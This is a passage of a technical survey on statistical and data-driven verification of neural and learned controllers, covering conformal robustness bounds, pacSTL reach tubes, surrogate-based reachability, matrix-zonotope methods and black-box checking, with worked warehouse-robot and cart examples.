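The margins also show a problem that can't be seen from ten passes alone. Because of sensor error and movement between readings, the robot could have come 0.15 m closer than recorded, so a recorded margin of 0.12 m doesn't guarantee that it stayed half a metre away. The 0.19 m bound is large enough to guarantee this, but it has lower coverage.

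Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a neural controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. For 228 steps, the pole's angle had to stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of the centre. With a 95% target, the lower bound on robustness averaged about 0.113 over 500 repetitions. At that bound, the pole stays within about 0.087 of upright, less than half the permitted angle, but the cart stays within 4.39 of the centre, hardly stricter than the requirement. This is because robustness is calculated by comparing the angle and distance margins directly, without rescaling either.

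The average bound was almost the same with 100 calibration runs as with 500, but coverage varies less with more runs. By the formula Lindemann and colleagues give, the standard deviation of the coverage falls from about 2.1 percentage points to 1.0.

A single bound for all conditions doesn't show which conditions leave a small margin. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, by Qin, Xia and colleagues, addresses systems whose uncertainty comes from a finite number of parameters. A surrogate model that predicts robustness from such parameters could show that the warehouse robot's margin shrinks as its load gets heavier. Calibration then measures the error in those predictions.

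### Evaluating a formula on a reach tube

Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, start from a reach tube with a PAC guarantee and turn it into an interval of robustness:

1. For each atomic proposition and each time step, find the lowest and highest margin of any state in the estimated reachable set. If h(x) is the margin at state x and R_t is the set at time t, this means minimizing and maximizing h(x) over all x in R_t.
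2. Combine these intervals by the usual robustness rules, applying each rule to the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For example, [0.10, 0.60] "and" [0.02, 0.08] gives [0.02, 0.08]. "Not" changes the signs and swaps the ends.
3. If the lower end of the final interval is zero or more, the formula holds for every run in the tube. If the upper end is negative, every run in the tube violates it. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

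Any run inside the tube has a robustness inside the interval, so the tube's ε and δ also apply to the interval. The ε must be the one for whole runs, because a formula can depend on any time step. Standard solvers can give exact results for the first step when the margins are linear or quadratic and the sets are convex. Other margins may need extra state variables or special algorithms.

Krasowski and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and a conventional controller. Over 5 seconds, the quadrotor had to stay at or below 1.5 m, settle at or above 0.85 m within the first second, and always have either a low speed or low rotation rate. They used 1,500 runs to fit an ellipsoid at each time step and tested the resulting tube on another 1,500, with δ = 10⁻⁹. For comparison, they computed a robustness interval directly from 1,500 runs and tested it on 1,500 others.

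| | pacSTL | Direct interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness interval | [0.035, 0.131] | [0.063, 0.120] |
| Bound on the share of runs outside it (ε) | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| Time to evaluate | 0.4 s | 6.6 s, including 6.1 s to generate runs |

Both methods verify the requirement, but the direct interval is narrower and has a much lower ε. The pacSTL bound is also very loose. The researchers simulated 150,000 more runs, and the robustness of every one was inside the pacSTL interval, so the true miss rate is below 0.002% with 95% confidence.

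As with a single unsafe region, the looseness comes partly from counting every run that leaves the tube. By the holdout formula, an ε of 9.1% means that roughly 75 of the 1,500 test runs left it. Most of these departures don't affect whether the temporal logic formula holds. For example, a quadrotor that drifts unusually far sideways leaves the tube but can still be at the right height.

Krasowski and colleagues also trace each end of the interval to the time step that produced it (for the quadrotor, 2.75 seconds for the lower end and 2.5 seconds for the upper), which shows where to look for problems. They propose computing ε from only these two steps, assuming that no other step determines the margin. For the quadrotor, this made the bound worse, at 13.8%, because the calculation adds the miss rates of the two steps. In their other example, in which two ships meet, the average ε fell slightly,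 from 4.1% to 3.6%, but in some situations up to 15% of sampled runs violated the assumption.

In the ship example, the researchers computed the other ship's tube once, then shifted and rotated it for each new situation. This works because a ship moves the same way regardless of its position or heading. Each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a check during operation.

### Why a formula can stay undecided when every run passes

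A tube contains the possible states at each time, but not which state leads to which. Suppose the warehouse robot has to drive past a scanner, and let c be zero or more when it is close enough to scan. In this invented example, some runs pass the scanner at second 8 and others at second 9:

| | c at second 8 | c at second 9 | Robustness of "eventually scanned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early run | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
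| Late run | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interval from the tube | [−0.30, 0.05] | [−0.30, 0.05] | [−0.30, 0.05] |

Every run satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.05, yet the interval includes negative values because the tube doesn't rule out a robot being away from the scanner at both second 8 and second 9. More data won't remove the negative values, because even the exact reachable sets give the same interval.

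"Or" has the same problem, because different runs can satisfy different sides of it. Formulas built only from "always" and "and" avoid the problem, at least for the lower end, because with exact sets the lowest margin anywhere in the tube belongs to a state that some run visits. The docking requirement is also easy to check if every robot is still in its dock at second 20.

A fitted set that is larger than the true one can also leave a formula undecided, like the box that contains the pillar. But sometimes the formula does fail for a few starts that the sampled runs missed, so an undecided verdict isn't evidence that the controller is safe.

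*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes by dividing the starting states into cells. A "mixed" cell contains both passing and failing starts, so no tube can give a single verdict for the whole cell. A "loose" cell contains only passing or only failing starts, but its tube is too wide to show this.

The researchers check controllers that steer from camera images. They replace the camera with a network that generates an image from the physical state, and use known equations for the motion. They split mixed cells along the predicted boundary between passing and failing. For loose cells, they split the state variable that most separates the controller's actions. On a cart-pole task with four state variables, this method left 8.2% of the starting set undecided within a fixed computing budget, compared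 with 21.9% when they split every variable in half. The verdicts are for the loop with generated images, and apply to the real camera only as far as the controller reacts to both kinds of image in the same way.

Splitting would also solve the problem in the scanner example if early and late runs began in different places, but not if they began in the same place and differed only because a pedestrian delayed the late ones.

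### Propagating sets through a surrogate

With a surrogate, one can compute a tube for a whole set of starting states instead of drawing one around recorded runs. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh build on the 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues, which propagates the starting states through a network that predicts whole runs and then widens the result. Predicting all steps at once avoids feeding each prediction, with its error, into the next. The software they use to propagate sets has an exact method and a faster approximate one that gives larger sets.

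The main change is in the calibration. The method scores each held-out run by its largest weighted prediction error and computes a single conformal threshold from those scores. It then widens the tube by that threshold, scaled for each variable and time step.

The checker can then evaluate a formula on the widened tube with the same interval rules as pacSTL.

Ordinary training minimizes the average squared error, which can leave a few runs with very large errors. Those runs determine how much the tube must widen. The researchers therefore train the network to reduce a high percentile of the error, which produced a tighter tube in their comparison.

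| System | State variables, steps | Training runs, time | Calibration runs | Time to compute the tube | Target coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic motion | 2, 50 | 100,000, 41 min | 10,000 | 23 s | 95% | 96.3% |
| Quadcopter with a neural controller | 12, 100 | 40,000, 124 min | 20,000 | 160 s | 99.99% | 100% |
| Unstable oscillator | 2, 50 | 40,000, 25 min | 30,000 | 1.6 s | 99.99% | 99.99% |

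The quadcopter result is feasible because each run gets a single score. The 2023 method, which uses separate margins, would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs for the same target.

These coverage targets hold on average over calibration sets. With 95% confidence, the quadcopter's threshold supports coverage of about 99.976%.

A network that predicts a whole run gets very large as the run gets longer. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi and colleagues instead train many small networks, each predicting a short segment directly from the starting state. They also centre the error margins on the average error and align them with the principal components, so the tube has to widen less.

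The largest test was a simulated vehicle powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps, covering 2 seconds. The researchers trained 400 networks, which took an average of 41 seconds each, and ran 4,000 set computations, which averaged 0.064 seconds each. They used 10,000 runs for training and 10,000 for calibration. The coverage target was 95%, with an allowance for small differences between simulated and real runs.

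### Writing the formula as a neural network

A formula evaluated on a surrogate's tube can still be undecided, for the reason the scanner example shows. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by turning the robustness calculation into a network and attaching it to the network that predicts the run. The combined network takes a starting state and outputs one number, the robustness.

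This works because robustness uses only minima and maxima once the predicates have values. A ReLU, the standard building block of many neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Writing r for this function,

min(x, y) = ½ [ r(x + y) − r(−x − y) − r(x − y) − r(y − x) ]

For x = 0.20 and y = 0.05, the formula gives ½(0.25 − 0 − 0.15 − 0) = 0.05. Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum. To take the minimum over many time steps, the network compares the values in pairs, keeps the smaller of each pair, and repeats until one remains. The warehouse robot's 200 steps take eight rounds. This part of the network needs no training because its weights are fixed.

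Propagating all starting states through the combined network gives a range of robustness values. The exact method keeps each predicted run whole until the final result, so it doesn't combine early scans from one run with late scans from another.

The researchers tested the method on neural controllers, using a network trained on simulated data in place of the plant. The first two requirements below involve reaching a target region within a time window while avoiding two other regions. The third requires a car that gets too close to the one ahead to restore its distance within three steps.

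| System | Steps | Method | Robustness range | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 state variables | 100 | Exact | [0.0150, 0.0161] | Satisfied | 1,167 s |
| | | Approximate | [−0.0319, 0.0256] | Undecided | 35 s |
| 3 state variables | 50 | Exact | [0.00576, 0.00581] | Satisfied | 1,903 s |
| | | Approximate | [−0.0308, 0.0136] | Undecided | 43 s |
| Cruise control, 6 state variables | 53 | Exact | [15.9, 38.5] | Satisfied | 260 s |
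| | | Approximate | [11.7, 41.7] | Satisfied | 24 s |

It makes sense to try the approximate method first, because it is 10 to 45 times faster here and is enough when the margin is large. An exact range that includes negative values is more informative than an approximate one, because it means some allowed start violates the formula in the surrogate. In another test, a controller had to visit four regions in order. Moving the time window for the last visit one step later reduced the lowest robustness from 0.103 to −0.327, so the method rejected the controller.

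All these verdicts are about the surrogate. A margin of 0.006 means little if the plant network's predictions are off by 0.01, and this study didn't calibrate that error. A checker can calibrate it on held-out runs by subtracting each run's actual robustness from the surrogate's prediction for the same start. Suppose the lowest predicted robustness over all allowed starts is 0.08, and the surrogate overestimated robustness by at most 0.03 on 99 held-out runs. Then a new run has a robustness of at least 0.05 with 99% probability, on average over calibration sets.

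Lindemann and colleagues use the same difference as a score when they predict robustness partway through a run. They call this approach "accurate". The alternative first puts error margins around the predicted states, and they call it "interpretable" because it shows which states threaten the requirement.

### Choosing a method

| | Direct calibration | pacSTL | Surrogate with a formula network |
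|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness | Tightest for a known formula | Looser, especially with "or" and "eventually" | Depends on the surrogate's error |
| Runs | 59 for 95% coverage with 95% confidence | 3,000 in the quadrotor test | At least tens of thousands for the quadcopter surrogate |
| A new formula | Recompute robustness on stored runs | Re-evaluate on the same tube | Build a new formula network, propagate and calibrate again |
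| Help with repairs | The worst runs, ready to replay | The time step and proposition behind the lowest margin | Starting states that fail in the surrogate |

If the checker keeps its old runs, direct calibration can compute a second formula's robustness on them. This would skip generating runs, which took 6.1 of the 6.6 seconds that direct calibration needed for the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they present reuse as a main advantage of pacSTL because direct calibration needs new samples when the formula changes. pacSTL still has the advantage that a tube the checker has already tested covers every formula over the same variables, including ones that people write later, just as it covers unsafe regions chosen after seeing the data.

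The worst recorded run is usually the best place to start repairs, because it happened and an engineer can watch it. A surrogate is more useful for finding which other initial states have the same problem, but any failure it predicts needs to be replayed on the real system or the original simulator.

Direct calibration is usually the best choice for a single agreed formula. Building a tube takes more work, but is worthwhile when requirements keep changing. Training a surrogate is worthwhile mainly when simulated runs are easy to generate and the check must cover a whole region of starting states.

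### When a margin is worth more than a count of passes

Suppose two controllers each pass all 300 runs under a rule that requires 0.5 m of clearance. Each then has a violation probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the closest approach in any run was 0.70 m for the first and 0.51 m for the second, their margins differ even though their pass counts are the same. The margins can also be checked against other thresholds without new runs. If the warehouse later requires 0.6 m, the first controller's runs already support the new rule with the same 1% bound. The second controller breaks the new rule in at least one of its recorded runs.

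However, the margins don't lower the 1% bound on how often the controller violates the 0.5 m rule. Even if the controller never came closer than 0.70 m in the data, a much tighter bound would require an assumption about how the margins vary beyond the data. Sudden failures, such as those from a misread image, would break that assumption.

A margin can be positive despite failures if the coverage target is too low. With 1,000 calibration runs and a 95% target, the lower bound on robustness is the 50th-lowest value, which could be well above zero even if one of the 49 runs below it ended in a collision. One collision in 1,000 runs bounds the violation probability at about 0.47% with 95% confidence, which is more useful than the margin if collisions are what matters.

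## Guarantees that cover every run

Recorded runs alone support only a PAC bound, which leaves a small share of runs uncovered. A guarantee for every run also requires assumptions about the plant, and it holds only if those assumptions are true.

### What the checker has to assume

The methods below combine these assumptions in different ways:

- The form of the dynamics. In a linear plant, the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the state, u is the controller's action, w is a disturbance, and A and B are unknown matrices. With five state variables and one action, A and B contain only 30 numbers, so a few dozen recorded transitions can narrow down the plant's behaviour everywhere. A polynomial plant of known degree has more unknown numbers, but still a fixed list of them.
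- A noise bound, which is a known set that contains every disturbance.
- A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the next state can change as the current state and action change.

All of them also need the full state at every step.

A noise bound can make the original requirement unprovable. If the bound allows people to walk at 2 m/s in any direction, someone can always walk into the warehouse robot even when it is stationary, so no controller can keep its distance in every run. A controller could instead satisfy the rule "whenever someone is within half a metre, the robot is braking or stationary" in every run.

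### Every model that fits the data

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, introduced a method for linear plants with a known noise bound:

1. Record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Compute a set of models that contains every A and B that could have produced these transitions with disturbances inside the bound.
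3. Apply all of these models to the set of starting states and allowed actions, add the noise set, and repeat for each time step.

The true plant is one of the models, so no run can leave the resulting sets.

A one-dimensional example can be worked by hand. Suppose a cart is coasting with its motor off. Each second its speed changes from x to ax + w, where a is unknown and the slope of the floor keeps w between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s. The log contains two transitions, from 2 to 1.06 m/s and from 1 to 0.46 m/s. (The true a is 0.5, but the checker doesn't know this.)

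The first transition means that 2a is between 0.96 and 1.16, so a is between 0.48 and 0.58. The second puts a between 0.36 and 0.56. Only values from 0.48 to 0.56 fit both.

With many state variables, computing this overlap is expensive, so the method uses a weighted sum instead. Because 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, the true a must equal

0.4(1.06 − w₁) + 0.2(0.46 − w₂) = 0.516 − 0.4w₁ − 0.2w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the two unknown disturbances. Letting each vary between −0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.516 ± 0.06, or 0.456 to 0.576. This range is slightly too wide. For example, a = 0.576 would require w₁ = w₂ = −0.1, but then the first transition gives a = 0.58 and the second gives 0.56.

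If the cart starts at between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s, its possible speeds are:

| Values of a | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| True value, 0.5 | 0.350 to 0.650 | 0.075 to 0.425 |
| All values that fit, 0.48 to 0.56 | 0.332 to 0.716 | 0.059 to 0.501 |
| Weighted sum, 0.456 to 0.576 | 0.310 to 0.734 | 0.042 to 0.523 |

So two transitions are enough to prove that the cart is always slower than 0.6 m/s after two seconds.

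In higher dimensions, the sets of states are zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. A matrix zonotope is the same with matrices, and it holds the set of models:

M = (X₊ − W) [X₋; U₋]†

The columns of X₋, U₋ and X₊ are the recorded states, actions and next states, and W is the set of possible disturbances. The symbol † marks the pseudoinverse, which gives weights like 0.4 and 0.2. Such weights exist only if the data are varied enough.

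A follow-up, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021), adds constraints that remove every model that doesn't fit the data. Applying the remaining models to a set of states still requires approximation, so the computed sets can be wider than necessary. On a simulated plant with five state variables and 30 recorded transitions, the method took about 0.008 seconds without the constraints and about 12 seconds with them. The computed sets contained the true reachable sets in both cases, and were smaller with the constraints. Using known facts about the plant, such as which variables don't affect each other, shrinks the sets further.

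### Adding the learned controller

Like CDDR, this method allows every permitted action at every step, including ones that the controller would never choose. If the checker knows the network's weights, a network verification tool can bound the actions that the policy can choose anywhere in the current set, and the next step uses only those actions. The calculation still doesn't track which action goes with which state, so the sets remain wider than necessary.

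The model set describes only the plant, so this method, unlike the probabilistic ones, doesn't need runs of the closed loop being checked. Logs from the warehouse robot's previous policy work as well as new ones, provided the plant hasn't changed. A log from another controller may even be better. If the policy being checked always brakes in proportion to speed, you can't tell from its log how much of the slowing comes from braking and how much from the chassis slowing down by itself.

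### Choosing inputs that shrink the sets

Data from the coasting cart are more informative when it moves faster. A single transition starting from 4 m/s instead of 2 m/s would determine a to within 0.025, because the same disturbance is smaller relative to the speed.

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design*, Xie, Raimondo and colleagues (2026) choose each input during data collection to add the most information in directions of state and action that the data cover poorly. They also replace the pseudoinverse with weights that let less noise through. For the cart, these weights are 0.5 and 0, which exclude the second transition. The resulting range is 0.48 to 0.58, with a width of 0.10 instead of 0.12.

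Their main test used a simulated linear plant with five state variables, three inputs and 60 transitions. After six steps, the sets compared with the true reachable set as follows:

| Inputs and weights | Volume relative to the true set | Equivalent stretch per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, pseudoinverse | 64 times | 2.3 times |
| Designed inputs, pseudoinverse | 42 times | 2.1 times |
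| Designed inputs, new weights | 17 times | 1.8 times |

The volume fell by 73%, but the improvement in each dimension was smaller. The new weights, which need no new data, contributed more than the designed inputs. Input design also requires an experimenter who can control the plant's inputs. In this test, those inputs could vary over ranges at least 200 times as wide as those in the runs being verified, which a real robot may not tolerate.

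Xie and colleagues claim that their final sets always lie inside the original ones. The cart is a counterexample, since its final range includes 0.58, which is outside the original range of 0.456 to 0.576. Both ranges contain the true value, so a checker can compute both and keep the overlap.

The method also works for plants that switch between several linear behaviours, if the checker knows where the switches happen. When a robot drives onto a wet patch of floor, that location is often unknown.

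### Nonlinear plants

For polynomial plants, Alanwar and colleagues treat each product of variables, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, as an extra variable with an unknown coefficient. They must include every product that appears in the true dynamics. Their example has two state variables and 140 transitions, and the calculation took about 0.03 seconds.

Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, also add variables to make the system close to linear. In one of their examples, the next value of x₂ depends on x₁², and adding x₁² as a third variable makes the system exactly linear. Usually some error remains, which they bound using a Lipschitz constant. They report much tighter reachable sets than those from earlier methods, particularly over long horizons, but there is no systematic way to choose the extra variables.

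If only a Lipschitz constant L is known about the system, the data must cover the whole region the system can reach. Let δ be the covering radius, so that every state-action pair in the region is within δ of a recorded one. Alanwar and colleagues fit a linear model at each step, find its largest errors on the recorded transitions, and add a margin for the gaps between those transitions.

Their published algorithm uses a margin of Lδ/2 on each side, which is too small. Suppose L = 1 and the next state is 0 at the recorded points −1 and 1, so δ = 1. A smooth function can rise to 0.9 halfway between them without its slope exceeding L. The fitted model predicts 0 there, so the margin extends only to 0.5. A safe margin is (L + m)δ, where m is the Lipschitz constant of the fitted model.

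On a simulated chemical reactor, the linear method's sets failed to contain the reachable set because the reactor isn't linear. The Lipschitz method gave larger sets that did contain it. On a small real car, the Lipschitz sets enclosed the recorded path, but only for predictions one step ahead.

### Proving a neural controller safe or stable from data

Semidefinite programs can account for the controller's weights directly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use such programs for linear plants with noise-free data to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state.

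The check first replaces each neuron with an inequality. A ReLU neuron with input v has an output z that is either 0 or v, so z(v − z) ≥ 0. The inequality also allows values between 0 and v, which makes the check conservative.

In a linear plant without noise, recorded transitions can replace the plant's equations. If the transitions are varied enough, every state-action pair is a weighted sum of recorded pairs, and its next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states.

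Finally, a solver looks for a function V(x) = xᵀPx that is positive everywhere except at the target, and for non-negative numbers λᵢ, such that

V(next state) − V(current state) + Σ λᵢ zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) < 0

for every combination of state and neuron outputs other than the target itself. The sum is never negative for the real network, so V must fall at every step. All the terms are quadratic, so this condition for infinitely many states reduces to a condition on one matrix, and standard software can search for a suitable P. If the search fails, the controller may still be stable.

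A related program bounds the state step by step to prove safety over a fixed number of steps. Another proves that the system never leaves a given set, which is useful for requirements with no time limit.

Wang and colleagues tested a lane-keeping car with four state variables and one input, so the checker needs at least five transitions. With five or more, the stability program gave almost the same answer as a check with the true equations, as expected, because five varied noise-free transitions determine the equations exactly. The safety check was much weaker. The car started within 0.1 of the lane's centre and had to stay within 2. The bound on its distance from the centre grew from about 0.1 after one step to 1.1 after two and 2.4 after three, so the proof covers only two steps.

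The paper also reports a proof, using five samples, that a pendulum with a 128-neuron controller is locally stable. According to its equations, however, the target is the position where the pendulum hangs straight down. The pendulum would settle there without a controller, so the proof is weak evidence that the method can verify a difficult controller.

*Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) extended the stability proof to noisy data. Its condition covers every linear plant that fits the data, given a limit on the total energy of the noise. The example is a linearized inverted pendulum with two state variables, a controller with two layers of 32 neurons, and three recorded transitions. From noise-free data, the method proved that the pendulum returns to upright from a region with area 1.76, about 3% of the permitted range of angles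 and speeds. With noise, the area fell to 1.42, and the noise limit allowed disturbances of only up to about 0.0007 in either variable.

The noise affects only the recorded data, and the stability claim assumes the pendulum later runs without disturbances, so it doesn't cover a push. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that closed-loop data may not be varied enough to meet their conditions. The matrix in the program grows with the number of neurons, so large policies take a lot of computation to check.

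| Method | Plant | Noise | What it proves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix zonotopes, linear | Linear | Known bound at each step | Every state up to a horizon lies in the computed sets | 5 state variables, 30 transitions |
| Matrix zonotopes, polynomial | Polynomial, with a known list of terms | Same | Same | 2 state variables, 140 transitions |
| Lipschitz version | Known Lipschitz constant and covering radius | Same | Same, if the margin is large enough | Simulated reactor, small real car |
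| Wang and colleagues | Linear | None | Stability, safety for a fixed number of steps, or staying in a set | 4 state variables, at least 5 transitions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear | None, or limited total energy in the data | Local stability | 2 state variables, 3 transitions |

### Why a Lipschitz constant is rarely enough

Dietrich and colleagues argue that it is seldom worthwhile to start from a PAC bound and enlarge the reachable set until it covers every run, because this requires an extra assumption and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

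Let h(x) be the amount by which a run from starting state x breaks the requirement, with negative values for runs that pass. Suppose h changes by at most L per unit of distance and the starts fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A violation could take the form of a narrow cone that reaches height γ at its peak. It is positive only within γ/L of the peak, and this smaller ball occupies a share (γ/L)ᵈ of all starts. So if the checker knows only that at most a share ε of starts fail, the worst violation can be as large as

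γ = L ε^(1/d)

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1%, this is 0.03 in two dimensions but 0.32 in six. Since ε is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, keeping the worst violation below γ takes about (L/γ)ᵈ samples. If L/γ is 10, that means 100 samples in two dimensions and a million in six, the same as a grid with ten points per dimension. A million runs at 20 seconds each would take 231 days, and a quadrotor model with 12 state variables would need a trillion runs.

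Placing the starting states on a grid instead of drawing them at random removes both layers of probability with about the same number of runs. Dietrich and colleagues therefore see little use for a compromise that removes only one layer. They add that someone who knows enough about the dynamics to remove the probability can often compute a guaranteed reachable set with conventional methods.

Their argument is convincing for a neural controller on a plant with many state variables and no known structure. It doesn't apply to the linear methods, which need far fewer samples because linearity determines what happens between and beyond them. With five state variables, thirty transitions were enough for a guarantee, while a grid with ten points per variable would have 100,000 points.

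### When an assumed bound is wrong

If a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, the model set may not contain the true plant, and the computed sets account for too little noise at each step. Either error can let a run leave the sets that were meant to contain every run.

The data can show that a bound is much too small. For the coasting cart, no value of a fits both transitions if the bound is below about 0.047, so the checker can reject any such bound. But a bound of 0.05 passes this test and leaves only values of a from 0.505 to 0.51. This range looks precise but excludes the true value of 0.5. The actual disturbance in the first transition was 0.06, but the checker can't detect this from the data because a slightly different value of a explains part of the disturbance.

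The plain weighted sum doesn't detect even obvious cases where no value fits the data. With a bound of 0.03, for example, no value fits, but the sum still returns a range of 0.498 to 0.534. A checker who uses it should separately test whether any single model fits the data.

*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* points out that engineers usually choose the noise bound from data or by judgement, and that some noise, such as Gaussian noise, has no finite bound. Suppose the checker sets the bound at three standard deviations of Gaussian noise. Each disturbance has only a 0.27% chance of exceeding it, but even with a single noisy variable, 42% of 200-step runs contain at least one disturbance that does.

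Measurement error needs a bound too. Alanwar and colleagues note that a suitable bound is hard to find because the effect of the error depends on the unknown matrix A. In simulation, the sets computed by their practical alternative contained the true reachable sets, but this is guaranteed only if the data happen to include the most extreme errors.

We also cannot prove from a finite log that an assumed Lipschitz constant L is large enough, since the floor might have an oily patch between two recorded positions. We can only prove that L is too small, if two nearby transitions have sufficiently different outcomes. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating L from the steepest slope between recorded points. Without noise, this estimate cannot exceed the true value, so any error is an underestimate, which is unsafe.

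A bound from physics, such as a motor's maximum torque, is therefore safer than the largest value in a log. Repeating the calculation with a larger bound also helps. Doubling the cart's noise bound to 0.2 raises its highest possible speed after two seconds from 0.52 to 0.77 m/s, so the proof that it stays below 0.6 m/s depends on the original bound being nearly right. If a bound is supported only by the fact that no recorded disturbance exceeded it, the evidence is statistical and the checker should report a probability.

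## Requirements with no time limit

The warehouse robot's requirement φ covers only 20 seconds, but some requirements have no time limit. The robot's operators may want it to stay at least half a metre from people for as long as it is in service, or to keep returning to both offices forever.

Finite runs are not enough to check these requirements, for two reasons. First, any fixed violation rate above zero makes a violation almost certain if the robot drives for long enough. Suppose the robot breaks the distance rule in 0.1% of 20-second runs. Over 1,000 independent runs, about five and a half hours of driving, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a rate of at most about 0.005% per run, and showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 58,000 runs without a violation. Second, no finite run can show that an "eventually"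 requirement has been violated, because the required event could still happen after the run ends.

Proving a claim about unlimited time requires an argument that covers every future step. The checker can build a finite model of the system and search all its loops, or find a quantity that changes in the required direction at every step. Both methods need assumptions that the recorded runs can't establish.

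### Black-box checking

Black-box checking learns a finite automaton from experiments and checks the requirement on it while the learning is still going on:

1. Restart the system, feed it a short sequence of inputs and record the outputs. Repeat until a small automaton reproduces everything recorded so far.
2. Run a model checker on the automaton and the LTL formula.
3. If the model checker returns a counterexample, replay it on the real system. If the system behaves as predicted, the violation is real. Otherwise the automaton is wrong, and the difference shows the learner where to refine it.
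4. If the automaton satisfies the formula, try more input sequences in search of any difference from the real system. Refine the automaton if one turns up.

Suppose a program sends the warehouse robot to office 1 and office 2 in turn. On each trip the tester either leaves the way clear or blocks it. The program has a fault: if someone blocks a trip to office 2, it never goes there again. The tester doesn't know that the program works like this:

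| State | Way clear | Way blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A (office 1 is next) | Visits office 1, goes to B | Waits, stays in A |
| B (office 2 is next) | Visits office 2, goes to A | Waits, goes to C |
| C (fault) | Visits office 1, stays in C | Waits, stays in C |

The requirement is ◇□clear → □◇office2, or "if the way is eventually clear for good, the robot keeps visiting office 2."

After trying each input once, the learner hypothesizes an automaton with one state, in which every clear trip goes to office 1. The model checker returns a counterexample in which the robot never visits office 2. On the real system, the second clear trip goes to office 2, so the counterexample is false and the learner adds a state.

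The new automaton alternates between the offices. After a blocked trip to office 2, the next clear trip goes to office 1, so the learner mistakes state C for state A. This two-state automaton satisfies the requirement, so the model checker finds no counterexample, and only step 4 can expose the mistake. The shortest sequence that does so is clear, blocked, clear, clear, one of the 16 possible sequences of four inputs. On the last input, the automaton predicts a visit to office 2, but the robot goes to office 1.

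With three states, the model checker finds the real fault: clear, blocked, then clear forever. A counterexample like this, with a finite start followed by an endless loop, is called a lasso. The tester can't replay the loop forever, but three repetitions are enough if the program has at most three states. Across the four moments before the loop and after each repetition, the program must have been in the same state at least twice, so it will keep repeating itself. Without a limit on the number of states, the tester can't rule out that the robot returns to office 2 on the fiftieth trip. If a simulator can save and compare complete states, the tester doesn't need this limit and can look for the repeated state directly.

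Step 4 is the weak point. With ten possible inputs, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, and a fault may appear in only one of them. Good test selection shortens the search, but it can guarantee that no difference remains only if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states. Random testing gives a PAC guarantee instead. If 299 random sequences all reveal no difference, then with 95% confidence the automaton is right on at least 99% of sequences drawn the same way. These sequences are also finite, so a pass doesn't prove that the requirement holds for unlimited time, and it is much weaker evidence than a confirmed violation.

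The method also assumes that the system has finitely many states, gives the same response to the same inputs, and can restart on demand. These assumptions suit the software that schedules the robot's trips, but not the whole closed loop, where position and speed vary continuously and floor grip differs from run to run.

### Automata from recorded labels

A checker who can record labels but not choose inputs can still build an automaton. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) assume in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* that the closed loop is deterministic, its starting states are drawn independently from one distribution, and each state has one of finitely many labels, such as the region the robot is in.

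The method cuts every recorded label sequence into overlapping windows of a fixed length. Each distinct window becomes a state of the automaton. One window can follow another if it starts with all but the first label of the previous window, so "abc" can be followed by any window that starts with "bc".

Suppose the warehouse robot's labels are 1 (office 1), c (corridor) and 2 (office 2), and every run is 1c2c1c2c… With windows of length two, the states are 1c, c2, 2c and c1. Since 1c can be followed by either c2 or c1, the automaton allows a run that alternates between office 1 and the corridor forever, so the automaton fails □◇2. With windows of length three, the states are 1c2, c2c, 2c1 and c1c, and each has only one successor. Model checking then shows that the robot keeps visiting both offices.

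*Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Linear Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2023) shows that longer windows give an equal or looser probability bound, because more runs are needed to produce all the windows seen.

The bound limits the chance that a new run contains a window absent from every recorded run. It comes from scenario optimization and depends on the smallest number of recorded runs that together include every recorded window. If the automaton satisfies the formula, every run made up of recorded windows does too, so only runs with a new window can violate it.

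This holds only up to the length of the recorded runs. For example, a number x might halve at each step until it is 0.0001 or less, then jump back to about ½. If x starts at random between 0 and 1, a two-step run contains the jump with probability 0.0001, so there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 such runs contains it. The automaton would then have no transition out of the lowest region, and a model checker would report that x eventually stays there forever. But x always jumps within 15 steps, so this conclusion about unlimited time is false for every start, even though the PAC bound on two-step runs is correct.

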